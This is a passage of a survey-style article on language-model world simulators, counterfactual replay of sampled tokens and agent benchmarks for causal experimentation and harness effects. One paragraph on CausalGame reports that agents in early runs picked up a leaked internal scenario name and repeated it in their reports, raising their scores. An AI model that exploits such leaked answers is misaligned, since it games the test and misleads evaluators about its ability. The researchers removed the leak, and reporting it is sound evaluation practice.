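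A second test avoids this problem. An agent carried out a whole task inside the trained simulator, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these repeated actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in the shop. The shop's ratio was lower largely because the simulator couldn't predict which products a search would return. When GPT-4o was the agent and the simulation began with real search results, the ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

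The simulators learned from records of GPT-4o's behaviour and were less reliable for agents that behaved differently. For example, a SciWorld simulator trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's attempts had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o mini. Training it instead on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents raised the ratio to 0.81, although GPT-4o mini wasn't one of the four. A simulator for choosing actions therefore needs training data that include bad actions, because the agent uses it to find out which actions are bad.

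### Errors over many steps

Each prediction in a long simulation usually starts from the one before. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that it gets 20 steps in a row right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A model would need about 99.5% accuracy per step to have a 90% chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) likewise warns that accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee reliable long simulations.

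The calculation gives the chance of a perfect run, but an agent may not need one. An error about the colour of a door does no harm if nothing later depends on it. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports fairly slow drift in practice. For simulators that write one token after another, the share of predicted states that passed a check fell from 96.1% in the first five steps to 89.4% after step 25. If every error had caused all later checks to fail, a model with 96.1% accuracy per step would have fallen to about 37% by then.

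In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the decline on CEO-Bench, a business simulation. The simulators predicted a company's cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues after a series of decisions. The table gives their scores out of 100.

| | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known values | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
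| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, one step at a time | 92.2 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Trained model, all steps in one response | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

Little changes in a single step, so repeating the last known values scores 90.1. GPT-5.2's score of 92.7 is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the effects of decisions. Its lead over repetition grows to about 10 points at ten steps, even though its score falls.

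The model in the last row receives the whole series of decisions and writes a list of changes for each step. An ordinary program applies these changes to the starting state and leaves everything else unchanged. The model never receives its own predicted states as input to another call. It also had extra rewards in training. The finished version's average score was 5.6 points higher than that of the model that worked one step at a time, but the difference was 3.1 points when both had the same training.

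The researchers also falsely stated in the starting state that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. This lowered the step-by-step model's score by 8 to 14 points at every distance, so the error persisted, but its effect did not grow steadily as the simulation got longer. The model that wrote all the changes in one response lost an average of 5.4 points when tested after the first stage of its training and 1.7 after the last. An irrelevant false fact made almost no difference to either model.

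Real feedback corrects errors of this kind by replacing the predicted state with an observed one. An agent that is 95% accurate still mispredicts about one step in 20, but if it checks the result after each action, its next prediction starts from what actually happened. The web agent from Gu and colleagues works this way, and they found that simulating just one step ahead worked best. Starting from real search results helped in WebShop for the same reason, because the results gave the simulator facts it couldn't have calculated.

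Feedback comes too late when an agent can't undo its action. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With at most two such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 32% and GPT-5's from 51% to 53%. GPT-4 Turbo gained the most, going from 18% to 33%. Three of the seven agents did worse with a limit of 50 checks than with a limit of two, including GPT-5, which fell back to 51.5%. The researchers attribute this to repeated checks changing the text the agent reads, and therefore how it behaves.

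### Does the prediction depend on the action?

A simulator can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing between actions. If most companies grow slowly whatever their managers do, a simulator that ignores decisions and predicts slow growth will usually be nearly right, but it will predict the same growth for every plan.

Wang and colleagues tested for this on CEO-Bench by continuing the same company history with three series of decisions, one for aggressive growth, one for cost cutting and one as a control. They gave a simulator one series and checked whether its prediction was closer to the result of that series than to those of the other two. To correct for differences in how far apart the results were, they subtracted the score of a forecaster that didn't know which series the company had followed.

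Only their finished model, which writes all the changes in one response, did significantly better than this forecaster, by a small margin of 0.024. Two trained models that worked directly from the raw history scored −0.040 and −0.036, even though their average accuracy on the main test was slightly above GPT-5.2's. Earlier versions of the finished model also showed no significant sensitivity to the decisions. The researchers report no result for GPT-5.2 on this test, so it is unclear whether a leading general-purpose model would do better. Anyone who wants to use a simulator for look-ahead should run a test like this one, because a model can fail this way without it showing in an ordinary accuracy score.

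### Replaying a model's own output

Wang and colleagues could compare the three futures because they could restart the company from the same point. People usually can't restart a past event, but a language model's output is an exception. It depends on the network, the prompt and the random numbers that a program uses to pick each token. If the program saves those numbers, it can reuse them with another prompt to work out what the model would have written.

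One common way to pick tokens is the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token, the program adds a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token. It then picks the token with the highest total. Each token's chance of being picked is exactly the probability that the network assigned to it.

Suppose a model recommends either "repair" or "replace", and the random numbers are 0.20 for "repair" and 1.00 for "replace".

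| | Probability of "repair" | Total for "repair" | Total for "replace" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.6 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 1.00 = 0.08 | "replace" |
| New prompt | 0.8 | −0.22 + 0.20 = −0.02 | −1.61 + 1.00 = −0.61 | "repair" |

With the same random numbers, the model would have written "repair" in response to the new prompt. Runs with new random numbers would instead show what the model tends to write, and one in five would produce "replace".

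*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to whole texts and describes a property called counterfactual stability. If the new prompt makes the original token more likely relative to the alternatives, the replay always picks that token again. In the example, the replay would still produce "replace" if a new prompt raised its probability from 0.4 to 0.5, while a fresh run would switch to "repair" half of the time.

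If nobody stored the random numbers, a program can infer them from the text, which is Pearl's abduction step. Many sets of numbers usually fit, so the result is a range of possible counterfactual texts. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the numbers this way and uses the counterfactual texts to show that common techniques for editing a network's behaviour have considerable side effects. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered random numbers to rewrite a student's text for a different target score while keeping it similar to the original.

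The answer depends on how the program samples, though. Another sampler could give each token the same probability as this one does for every prompt and still pair outputs across prompts differently, as in the two worlds that pass the same trial. If the program used the Gumbel-max trick and kept its random numbers, the replay shows what it would have produced. Otherwise, the result rests partly on an assumption. The model itself can't do the calculation in either case because the random numbers aren't in its input, so its account of what it would have produced for another prompt is an ordinary prediction.

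### Replaying an agent and its environment

A different prompt may lead an agent to take a different action and so get a different response from the environment. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extends replay to this case. In its example, an operator asks an agent to configure a mobile-phone base station. The agent chooses the settings, receives measurements of speed and delay, and writes a report. The operator then wonders what the report would have been after a different request.

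Their method works in five steps:

1. Change the request.
2. Retrieve the random numbers that the language model used, and estimate the hidden conditions in the network from the settings and measurements. A neural network trained on simulated examples makes this estimate.
3. Replay the model's choice of settings with the new request and the stored random numbers.
4. Run the simulator with the new settings and the estimated conditions.
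5. Replay the writing of the report with the new measurements.

The test of the method used Llama 3 8B and an emulated phone network, which could be rerun under identical conditions to obtain the true answer. The method itself used a simpler simulator of the same network. In 100 cases, GPT-4 judged which of three candidate reports was closest to the true one. It chose the method's replay in 92 cases, a fresh run of the full emulator with the new request in eight, and a fresh run of the simpler simulator in none. The replay's average error in predicted speed was also about half that of the fresh emulator run (0.15 against 0.28). The emulator was the more accurate system, but its fresh run didn't take into account the conditions on the original occasion.

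Because the estimate of those conditions is uncertain, Farzaneh and colleagues can also generate a set of reports. They draw different plausible conditions, keep each report that is good enough and not too similar to the ones they already have, and stop when the best report passes a quality threshold. They choose the thresholds using calibration cases with known true answers. The guarantee is

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

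where R is the share of future cases in which the set contains no acceptable report. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, calibration has at least a 95% chance of producing thresholds that fail in no more than 10% of cases.

The proof treats the choice of thresholds as a statistical test. If a set of thresholds failed in 10% of cases, it would pass 50 calibration cases without a failure only about once in 200 attempts, so a perfect record is good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. The method adjusts for having tried many thresholds and returns no thresholds if none pass.

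The guarantee doesn't require an accurate simulator, because calibration compares the reports with true answers. A poor simulator makes it harder to find thresholds that pass, or requires more attempts per case. But the guarantee covers the set as a whole and doesn't identify which report in it is acceptable. It also holds only on average, over cases like those in the calibration data. In the experiment, a language model decided which reports were acceptable.

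The main obstacle to using the method outside a simulation is getting the calibration data. Each case needs the report the agent would have written after the other request, under the same conditions. Farzaneh and colleagues could rerun their emulator with the same random seed, but an operator can't recreate yesterday's phone traffic and radio interference to try different settings.

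## Can models find causes by choosing their own experiments?

A phone operator can't recreate yesterday's traffic, but it can learn what a setting does in general by changing it tomorrow and measuring the result. Many causal questions are about general effects like this rather than one past occasion. An agent with access to the settings can run the same kind of experiment, and the results can distinguish between causal models that fit the old records equally well.

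In the earlier example of two matching lamps, a few trials with one switch were enough to tell the rival models apart. Problems with more variables usually require experiments on more than one of them. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to change one factor, keep the other conditions fixed, and compare the result with a reference condition. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well language models do this, but all of them are preprints, so their results call for more caution than those of reviewed studies.

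### Direct and indirect causes

Suppose A affects B, and B affects Y:

B = 2A
Y = 3B

An experimenter who doesn't know these equations wants to find the direct causes of Y, which are the variables that appear in Y's equation. Each experiment in the table compares two groups. The last column gives the change in Y per unit change in the variable the experimenter varied.

| Experiment | Y in one group | Y in the other | Effect per unit |
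|---|---|---|---|
| A set to +1 or −1, B left alone | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| A set to +1 or −1, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B set to +1 or −1, A held at 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

In the uncontrolled experiment, A has a large effect on Y, but all of it passes through B, so holding B fixed removes the effect. An uncontrolled experiment can also hide a direct cause. If the equation for Y were Y = 3B − 6A, changing A would have no effect on Y, because A's effect through B would cancel its direct effect. Holding B fixed would reveal the direct effect of −6.

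The uncontrolled experiment can be used to predict correctly what happens to Y when someone sets A, which is often what a decision-maker needs. But it doesn't show that A acts on Y directly. Whether a cause is direct also depends on the list of variables, since B would become an indirect cause if someone measured another variable between B and Y.

### A test with hidden equations

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, built a test around this distinction. Each task works as follows:

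1. A program generates hidden linear equations and a population of simulated individuals. Each individual has its own fixed noise and slightly different coefficients.
2. The agent receives the names of the variables, their ranges, a budget, and a list of which variables it may set. The names are random strings, so it can't guess from them what affects what.
3. The agent buys data. An observation shows the values of some randomly drawn individuals. In an experiment, which costs more per individual, the agent chooses which variables to set and two sets of values, and the program divides the individuals between them at random.
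4. The agent names the direct causes of an outcome Y and estimates the effect of each.

The main score is exact recovery, the share of tasks in which the agent names every direct cause and nothing else. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. (They counted Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, with and without extended thinking.)

The tasks can be solved by an ordinary statistical procedure that screens the variables using observations, runs one controlled experiment for each variable, and applies a standard significance test. It found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials with the default budget, but in only 60 with a fifth of that budget, so the default leaves some margin, but not a large one.

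Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ready-made set of observations and experiments for 15 systems to test whether models fail at collecting evidence or at interpreting it. Claude named exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the experiments held the other variables fixed, and in nine when the experiments let them vary. It could have requested more data in either case. In the second case, it could also have used regression to estimate direct effects from the observations, but it would first have had to notice that the experiments didn't measure direct effects. With only 15 systems, some of the difference could be luck.

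Across 3,779 scored episodes from all the models, the researchers attribute 94.5% of the errors to a step before the final inference. For example, the agent had never tested the variable, had tested it without holding the others fixed, or had used too few individuals. The scoring inflates this figure because it assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so an agent that never ran a test can't be counted as misreading it. The scoring also counts a variable as never tested if the agent reached its conclusion by regression on observations, although regression can be a valid method here. The comparison of 14 with nine is cleaner evidence that collecting the right data is the harder part, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

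The kind of error depended on the structure of the system. In systems where some variables act through others, as in the chain above, uncontrolled experiments accounted for 44% of errors. In systems without such intermediate variables, they accounted for only 1%, while 69% of errors concerned variables the agent had never tested.

### Money, tools and instructions

In a comparison of six models on the same 15 systems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per episode, and the other four ran at most one. A model's price tier was a poor guide to its score. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, recovered the exact causes in 93% of the systems, more than any "pro" model in the comparison.

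Liu and colleagues tried four ways to improve the results without changing the model. Giving agents 125 times the budget raised exact recovery from 17% to 78%. But they ran no controlled experiments at any budget below the largest, and even there they ran one in only 15% of episodes. The extra money paid for tests of more variables, not for better tests. The share of errors from variables never tested fell from 90% to zero, while the share from uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%. (Only 16 errors remained at the largest budget, so the last figure is rough.)

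A set of four statistical tools did at least as well at the original budget, because agents could apply the tools to observations, which used little of the budget. This works only because the systems have no hidden variables, so a regression that includes the right observed variables gives the direct effects without any experiment. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that an agent can experiment, and one has to check whether it used its budget for observations or experiments. Another set of tools, for checking a proposed causal structure, made no difference. The researchers think this is because the agents had not yet worked out a structure to check.

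Limiting how many individuals an agent could buy at once had a surprisingly large effect. Exact recovery rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. A limit of seven worked best, which is close to what statistical theory recommends. The standard formula for the number of individuals per group is

n = 16σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in Y and δ is the smallest effect the experimenter wants to detect. If σ² is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, for example, n is 6.4. Holding other variables fixed also removes the variation they would add to Y, so a controlled experiment needs fewer individuals.

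According to Liu and colleagues, the limit works because it sets a sample size that agents fail to choose for themselves. That doesn't explain why agents also began to hold other variables fixed. Perhaps smaller purchases left them with money for follow-up experiments, but the study doesn't test this.

The researchers also wrote a five-step procedure and gave it to three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted. With it, the models ran 2.7 to 4.5 controlled experiments per episode, and their exact recovery rates were 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure. The researchers conclude that instructions can give a model the behavior but not the capability. This seems too strong, because two of the three models given the procedure scored higher than the other two models that experimented properly without being told to, which reached only 60% and 53%.

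### Against a classical algorithm

Classical methods for choosing interventions start from an explicit causal model or from probabilities over such models (*ACED-Bench*, 2026), while a language-model agent can start from a description in words. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) compared a classical method with two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

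Their systems have four to seven variables, linear equations and no hidden common causes. Each participant receives between 15 and 50 observations, may set one variable at a time within a small budget, and must submit the whole causal diagram. The classical method combines the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions:

1. Start with a link between every pair of variables.
2. Remove a link if the two variables become independent once other variables are taken into account. In the chain above, A no longer helps to predict Y once B is known, so the link between A and Y goes.
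3. Work out the direction of the links where possible. If two variables are independent of each other but both have a link to a third, both arrows must point to the third.
4. Set the variable that has the most links without a direction. Neighbours whose averages shift are its effects, and the others are its causes. Repeat this while the budget lasts.

The last step is necessary because observations often don't determine the direction of causation. The chain from A through B to Y produces the same pattern of dependence as a chain from Y through B to A, or a system in which B causes both A and Y.

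The table shows the results with interventions. Precision is the share of submitted arrows that were right, recall is the share of true arrows that the participant found, and F1 combines the two. The random baseline draws a diagram without using any data.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 67% | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 19% | 23% |
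| Random baseline | 35% | 25% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 did no better than the random baseline, which is high because the diagrams are crowded. For example, those with four variables contain five of the six possible links, so random guesses are often right. On a sparser set of diagrams, the baseline's F1 score fell from 23.6% to 16.9%. Deb and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the results as a "benchmark audit and calibration report", and they plan to correct the problem in the next version. They also used only eight systems at each of six levels of difficulty, and a single prompt design for each model.

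The comparison favours the algorithm because the equations satisfy its assumptions exactly, and because the language models could not run code and had to read the numbers from the prompt. An agent with Python could run PC itself. Claude still beat the algorithm on the two levels with the fewest observations, with F1 scores of 37% against 31% and 32% against 15%.

Interventions gave the two language models access to better evidence on this test, but they got no clear benefit from it. GPT-5.4's F1 score hardly changed, and Claude's fell from 36% to 32%. The PC algorithm's F1 rose from 14% to 43% with interventions, partly because PC leaves a link without a direction when observations aren't enough to determine it, and such links don't count toward the score.

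Statistical tools didn't help either. When the models could request correlations and tests of independence, Claude's F1 fell to 28% and GPT-5.4's to 19%, because they intervened less and committed to fewer arrows. Liu and colleagues found that statistical tools did help, perhaps because the tasks differ. Regression can find the direct causes of one known outcome, but tests of independence can't determine the direction of a link when the observational data fit either direction.

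### Correct predictions from a partial diagram

An agent may find enough of the causal structure to make a prediction without finding all of it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured prediction and discovery of the causal structure separately in a fictional laboratory. The agent receives records of crystals, which list each crystal's resonance frequency and properties such as temperature and radiation. It can adjust one property of a test crystal at a time and see how the rest respond. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal that obeys the same hidden equations, and state the causal diagram and the equation for frequency. The study tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and Qwen3.5 with and without written reasoning.

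Adjusting a property in this laboratory doesn't quite match Pearl's do(X = x), because it changes only the property's base value and leaves the influence of its causes in place. If temperature equals a base value plus twice the radiation, setting the base to 50 while the radiation is 10 gives a temperature of 70. The experiment still shows which properties respond to temperature.

On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of tasks when it had 20 observations and no experiments, but the F1 for its causal diagram was only 0.47. With five observations and up to 20 experiments, it predicted correctly in 80% of tasks and its F1 rose to 0.80. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can predict well without recovering the mechanism.

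The detailed results support a milder reading, that GPT-5.2's diagram from observations alone was incomplete but its predictions didn't come from a false theory. Every arrow it named was correct, including all the arrows into frequency, and so were its coefficients for the frequency equation. Its F1 was low because it named only 32% of all the arrows. The missing ones linked other properties to one another, and it didn't need them for the prediction. Experiments helped it fill in the rest of the diagram, and the share of arrows it found rose to 78%.

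Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of experiments instead of letting it choose. Its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct on systems with four variables, and from 24% to 44% on systems with six. The F1 for the diagram fell by about 0.06 in both cases. The researchers infer from this that choosing its own experiments helps a model recover the structure, but the drop is small and they ran each of the 50 tasks only once. The large gain in accuracy suggests that GPT-5-mini had been choosing uninformative experiments, which is consistent with Claude's score of 14 out of 15 on ready-made evidence.

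### Stopping too soon

In the crystal laboratory, GPT-5-mini ran only about half of the experiments it was allowed, whether it succeeded or failed. In failed runs, its final equations often contradicted data it had already collected. Adding a step in which it checked its theory against those data before committing to it raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer and stronger model, makes similar mistakes in *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulations of real laboratories. It scored zero in 16 runs, and 12 of those failed because of a decision about experiments. Most often, it accepted an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Only eight of 21 failed runs used at least 90% of the budget, so running out of money was not the usual problem.

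An agent's stated plan also doesn't fully predict what it will do. In *TwinLab-Bench*, decisions that the agent fully described in advance earned 87% of the available score, but decisions missing from the plan still earned 62%. Testing a model only on its description of an experiment would misjudge many of its decisions.

### Records that contain only survivors

Unlike the other benchmarks, *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a misleading sample of observations. The agent designs drones by dividing protection among seven parts, but it can inspect only the drones that come back.

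In one scenario, a drone's working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find it. Drones whose antennas broke in a storm were harder to detect, which is why they came back. The best design therefore leaves the antenna unprotected, even though most of the returning drones have damaged antennas, which makes better protection seem sensible. An agent could discover this by sending out two groups of drones that differ only in antenna protection and comparing how many survive.

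The agent may deploy 200 drones in at most ten batches before it submits a final design, which the program then tests on 1,000 drones. The study covers 14 scenarios and 30 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 49% for the initial design and 52% for random ones. The best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. An earlier version of the study appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop.

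Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of causal thinking. But they calculated the best designs from the hidden equations, which no agent has. With 20 drones per batch and a true survival rate of 70%, the observed rate will often be off by ten percentage points. They don't report how well a good statistician would do with the same 200 drones, so it is unclear how much of the gap better reasoning could close.

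Replacing the misleading records with a balanced sample raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%. More reasoning didn't have a comparable effect. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at the highest.

Only 5–7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning in their final reports, and the language models that graded the reports agreed only moderately on causal reasoning. The record of submitted designs provides a check that doesn't depend on these graders. In about 10% of 504 sessions with the antenna problem, the agent tried a design with little antenna protection and then submitted one with more. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 tried an antenna setting of 5, saw 70% of the drones survive, and submitted a setting of 10.

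The researchers also count it as a failure when an agent tries no more than two values for some part, which happened in 74% of those sessions. This criterion is questionable because an experimenter with seven parts and ten batches has to leave some parts alone, and a controlled experiment requires holding parts fixed.

Some agents found the answer without experimenting. In early runs, the program that agents used to deploy drones accidentally revealed the scenario's internal name, such as "deployment zone trap". Depending on the model, 20% to 62% of final reports repeated the name, and access to it raised survival in those runs by an average of 18.5 points. Chen and colleagues removed the name before they collected their main results.

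## How much does the surrounding program change what the same model achieves?

The accidental clue in the drone program improved the results without any change to the models. Results can also depend on ordinary features of the scaffold, such as which tools it offers, how much of the earlier conversation it passes back, and when it forces an answer. Researchers measure these effects by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold, which software developers often call a harness. The October 2026 version of *ACED-Bench* does this for problems that require causal evidence.

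### One model in four programs

One part of the benchmark, ACED-QUERY, describes an invented system in words but hides its causal diagram and probabilities. Its harder set has 70 tasks. The agent must find all the causes or effects of a variable in ten of them and make a decision in the other 60. In one decision task, the agent has to find a change to a medical screening programme that detects disorders earlier without adding to the burden of false positives. The right choice is a wider panel of metabolic tests, which raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and hardly affects false positives. An agent can establish this only by comparing how the possible changes affect both outcomes.

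The researchers tested 17 models in four designs:

- *Guess only.* The model answers from the question, without data.
- *Data.* It can request observations or the results of interventions, and reads summaries of them.
- *Data and code.* It can also write Python programs to analyse the data.
- *Modular.* The scaffold has separate stages for planning, writing code, interpreting the output and designing the next experiment.

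An agent that uses data has four turns. The final answer takes one, which leaves at most three for requesting data. A request that the interface rejects still uses a turn. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The guess-only scores come from a larger, separate set of tasks, so they are only a rough baseline.

| | Guess only | Data | Data and code | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 83 | 86 | 94 |
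| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40 | 86 | 89 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 83 | 79 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 71 | 81 | 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42 | 63 | 77 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 64 | 77 | 41 |

All 17 models scored higher with data than without. Requesting data also gives an agent extra calls to the model, but the extra thought probably explains little of the gain, because a program generated the hidden probabilities and reasoning alone can't reveal them. The variables' names don't seem to reveal much either. Replacing them with labels such as X1 in a related set of questions lowered the guess-only accuracy of two Claude models by only about one point.

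Code raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of ten. Astra gained 13 points, while Opus 5.5 gained three, a difference of two tasks. Agents without code already received summaries of the data, which probably limited what code could add.

The modular design gave Opus 5.5 its best score and Astra its worst score among the setups that had data. On the 12 decisions that, like the screening example, require avoiding harm to a second outcome, Astra scored 50% with code and zero with the modular design. Too few turns can't fully explain the drop, because Astra also fell from 94% to 62% on easier yes-or-no questions, which state the comparison to make and so should need fewer requests. A hand-written procedure that targets the quantity each question asks about scored between 87% and 96% on the harder set within the same four turns, depending on how much data each request returned.

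The interface may also have put some models at a disadvantage. A Claude model translates the agents' requests into database queries, and 94% of requests from Claude agents were valid, compared with 79% from other agents. If rejections were independent, a Claude agent would get three requests in a row accepted about 83% of the time, and a non-Claude agent about 50%. The 79% average includes much weaker models, though, so Astra may have had fewer rejections.

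When the researchers replaced the four-turn limit with a limit of 5,000 rows of data and ten requests, nine models gained an average of 7.3 points on the decision tasks with code, 4.2 with data alone and 2.6 in the modular design. The four-turn limit therefore lowered scores most for agents with code, and a comparison of designs under that limit partly measures how well each one works with few turns.

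Finding the right evidence was a common difficulty here too. A language model read each turn of the modular runs and judged whether that turn had produced adequate evidence for the correct answer. Even without a turn limit, only 35% of the failed runs ever produced such evidence. A human annotator agreed with the model's judgments on about 85% of 48 sampled turns.

### Repairing a fault

ACED-REPAIR is closer to a real investigation. Something is holding back a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and the agent runs experiments to find the cause and correct it. In one world, a greenhouse irrigates its plants about 12 times a day, although 25.6 would be best. This sets off a hidden shortage of nutrients that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can measure dead leaf tissue, which is a valid sign of the hidden problem, but several other things could mislead it:

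- Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause.
- Three controls lower the yield if the agent sets them too high.
- Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield only because all three depend on which batch of plants the greenhouse is growing.

Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. The benchmark assigns realistic names to the variables at random, so a model cannot reliably find this setting by remembering facts about greenhouses.

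The agent submits a fix and an account of the causes. The benchmark tests the fix and checks whether the account names a valid sign of the hidden cause, identifies the misleading correlations, and gets the direction of the controls' effects right. It accepts an answer only if the fix works and the account is good enough. The average acceptance rate over three runs was 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. This reverses the order from the modular version of ACED-QUERY.

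Opus's score is low partly because it often found a working fix without explaining the system well enough. Its fixes worked in 38% of cases, but it gave an acceptable explanation in fewer than half of those. Astra's fixes worked in 53% of cases, and it gave an acceptable explanation in about four in five of them.

Agents failed in almost every world with two independent causes. Correcting only one cause can leave the outcome poor, so an agent that changes one setting at a time may dismiss a setting that is part of the solution. Controlled experiments on single variables worked well in the linear systems described earlier, but they may not be enough in these worlds.

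A simple statistical procedure found working fixes about as often as Astra did:

1. Collect one batch of observations.
2. Rank the settings by how strongly each correlates with the outcome.
3. Test the top three by raising and lowering them.
4. Search for the best value of the most promising one or two.

The correlation procedure fixed 52.8% of the benchmark's 540 test worlds, compared with Astra's 53% on a smaller set. Causal-discovery procedures, which first tried to learn a causal diagram, fixed between 40% and 45%. All the procedures had some advantages over the agents, because they kept every row of data in memory and didn't have to phrase requests in words. Even so, a working fix seems to be weak evidence that an agent understands the system. The correlation procedure uses experiments to reject bad candidate fixes and never needs to explain why the remaining one works. Neither it nor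 the best causal-discovery procedure fixed any world with competing causes or hidden subtypes.

### Memory, budget and luck

In the standard version of ACED-REPAIR, the agent doesn't receive the whole conversation at each turn. The table compares the percentages of accepted answers and working fixes in three standard runs with those in one run where the agent received the full history.

| | Accepted, standard runs | Accepted, full history | Fixed, standard runs | Fixed, full history |
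|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41, 48, 39 | 56 | 50, 59, 50 | 65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43, 22, 31 | 43 | 50, 35, 46 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17, 17, 19 | 19 | 39, 35, 39 | 52 |

Acceptance for Sol fell from 43% to 22% when the researchers ran the same test again. A standard significance test gives p = 0.003 for that difference, so either it was a rare coincidence or something changed that the researchers didn't control. The set of worlds is also small (54, judging by the percentages and p-values), so a handful of them can move a score by ten points.

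The researchers compared each full-history run with the model's first standard run. Sol's first run happened to be the best of its three, so full history appeared to make no difference to acceptance, but compared with Sol's average, acceptance rose by 11 points. Astra's gain depends less on the choice of comparison: it was 15 points over its first run and 13 over its average. With full history, acceptance for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose from 4% to 19%, while Claude Haiku 5.5's rose only from 11% to 13%.

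Giving Opus 5.5 its full history raised the share of working fixes but hardly changed acceptance. A budget of 30 experiments raised acceptance from 17% to 30% and working fixes from 39% to 48%. With only eight experiments, acceptance was 13% and working fixes fell to 26%. Perhaps a good account requires testing controls unrelated to the fix, which takes extra experiments. But each changed setting had only one run, and given Sol's results, it would be rash to rely on the exact figures.

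### Memory in unfamiliar games

Memory made a larger difference in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The player receives no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Because it sees the results of its own actions, it can learn P(outcome | do(action)) directly. The score compares the number of actions the model used with the number people needed, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model completed 60% of the games.

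ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). The table shows scores and costs at four levels of reasoning effort.

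| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 points. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter's scores may be due to chance.

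The Provider Adapter's advantage must come from how the harnesses preserve what the model has seen and worked out. The games were the same in both harnesses. Neither harness includes a code interpreter by default, so exact tools don't explain the advantage. More computation doesn't explain it either, because the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

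But the two harnesses differ in more than one aspect of memory. OpenAI tested similar changes in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change.

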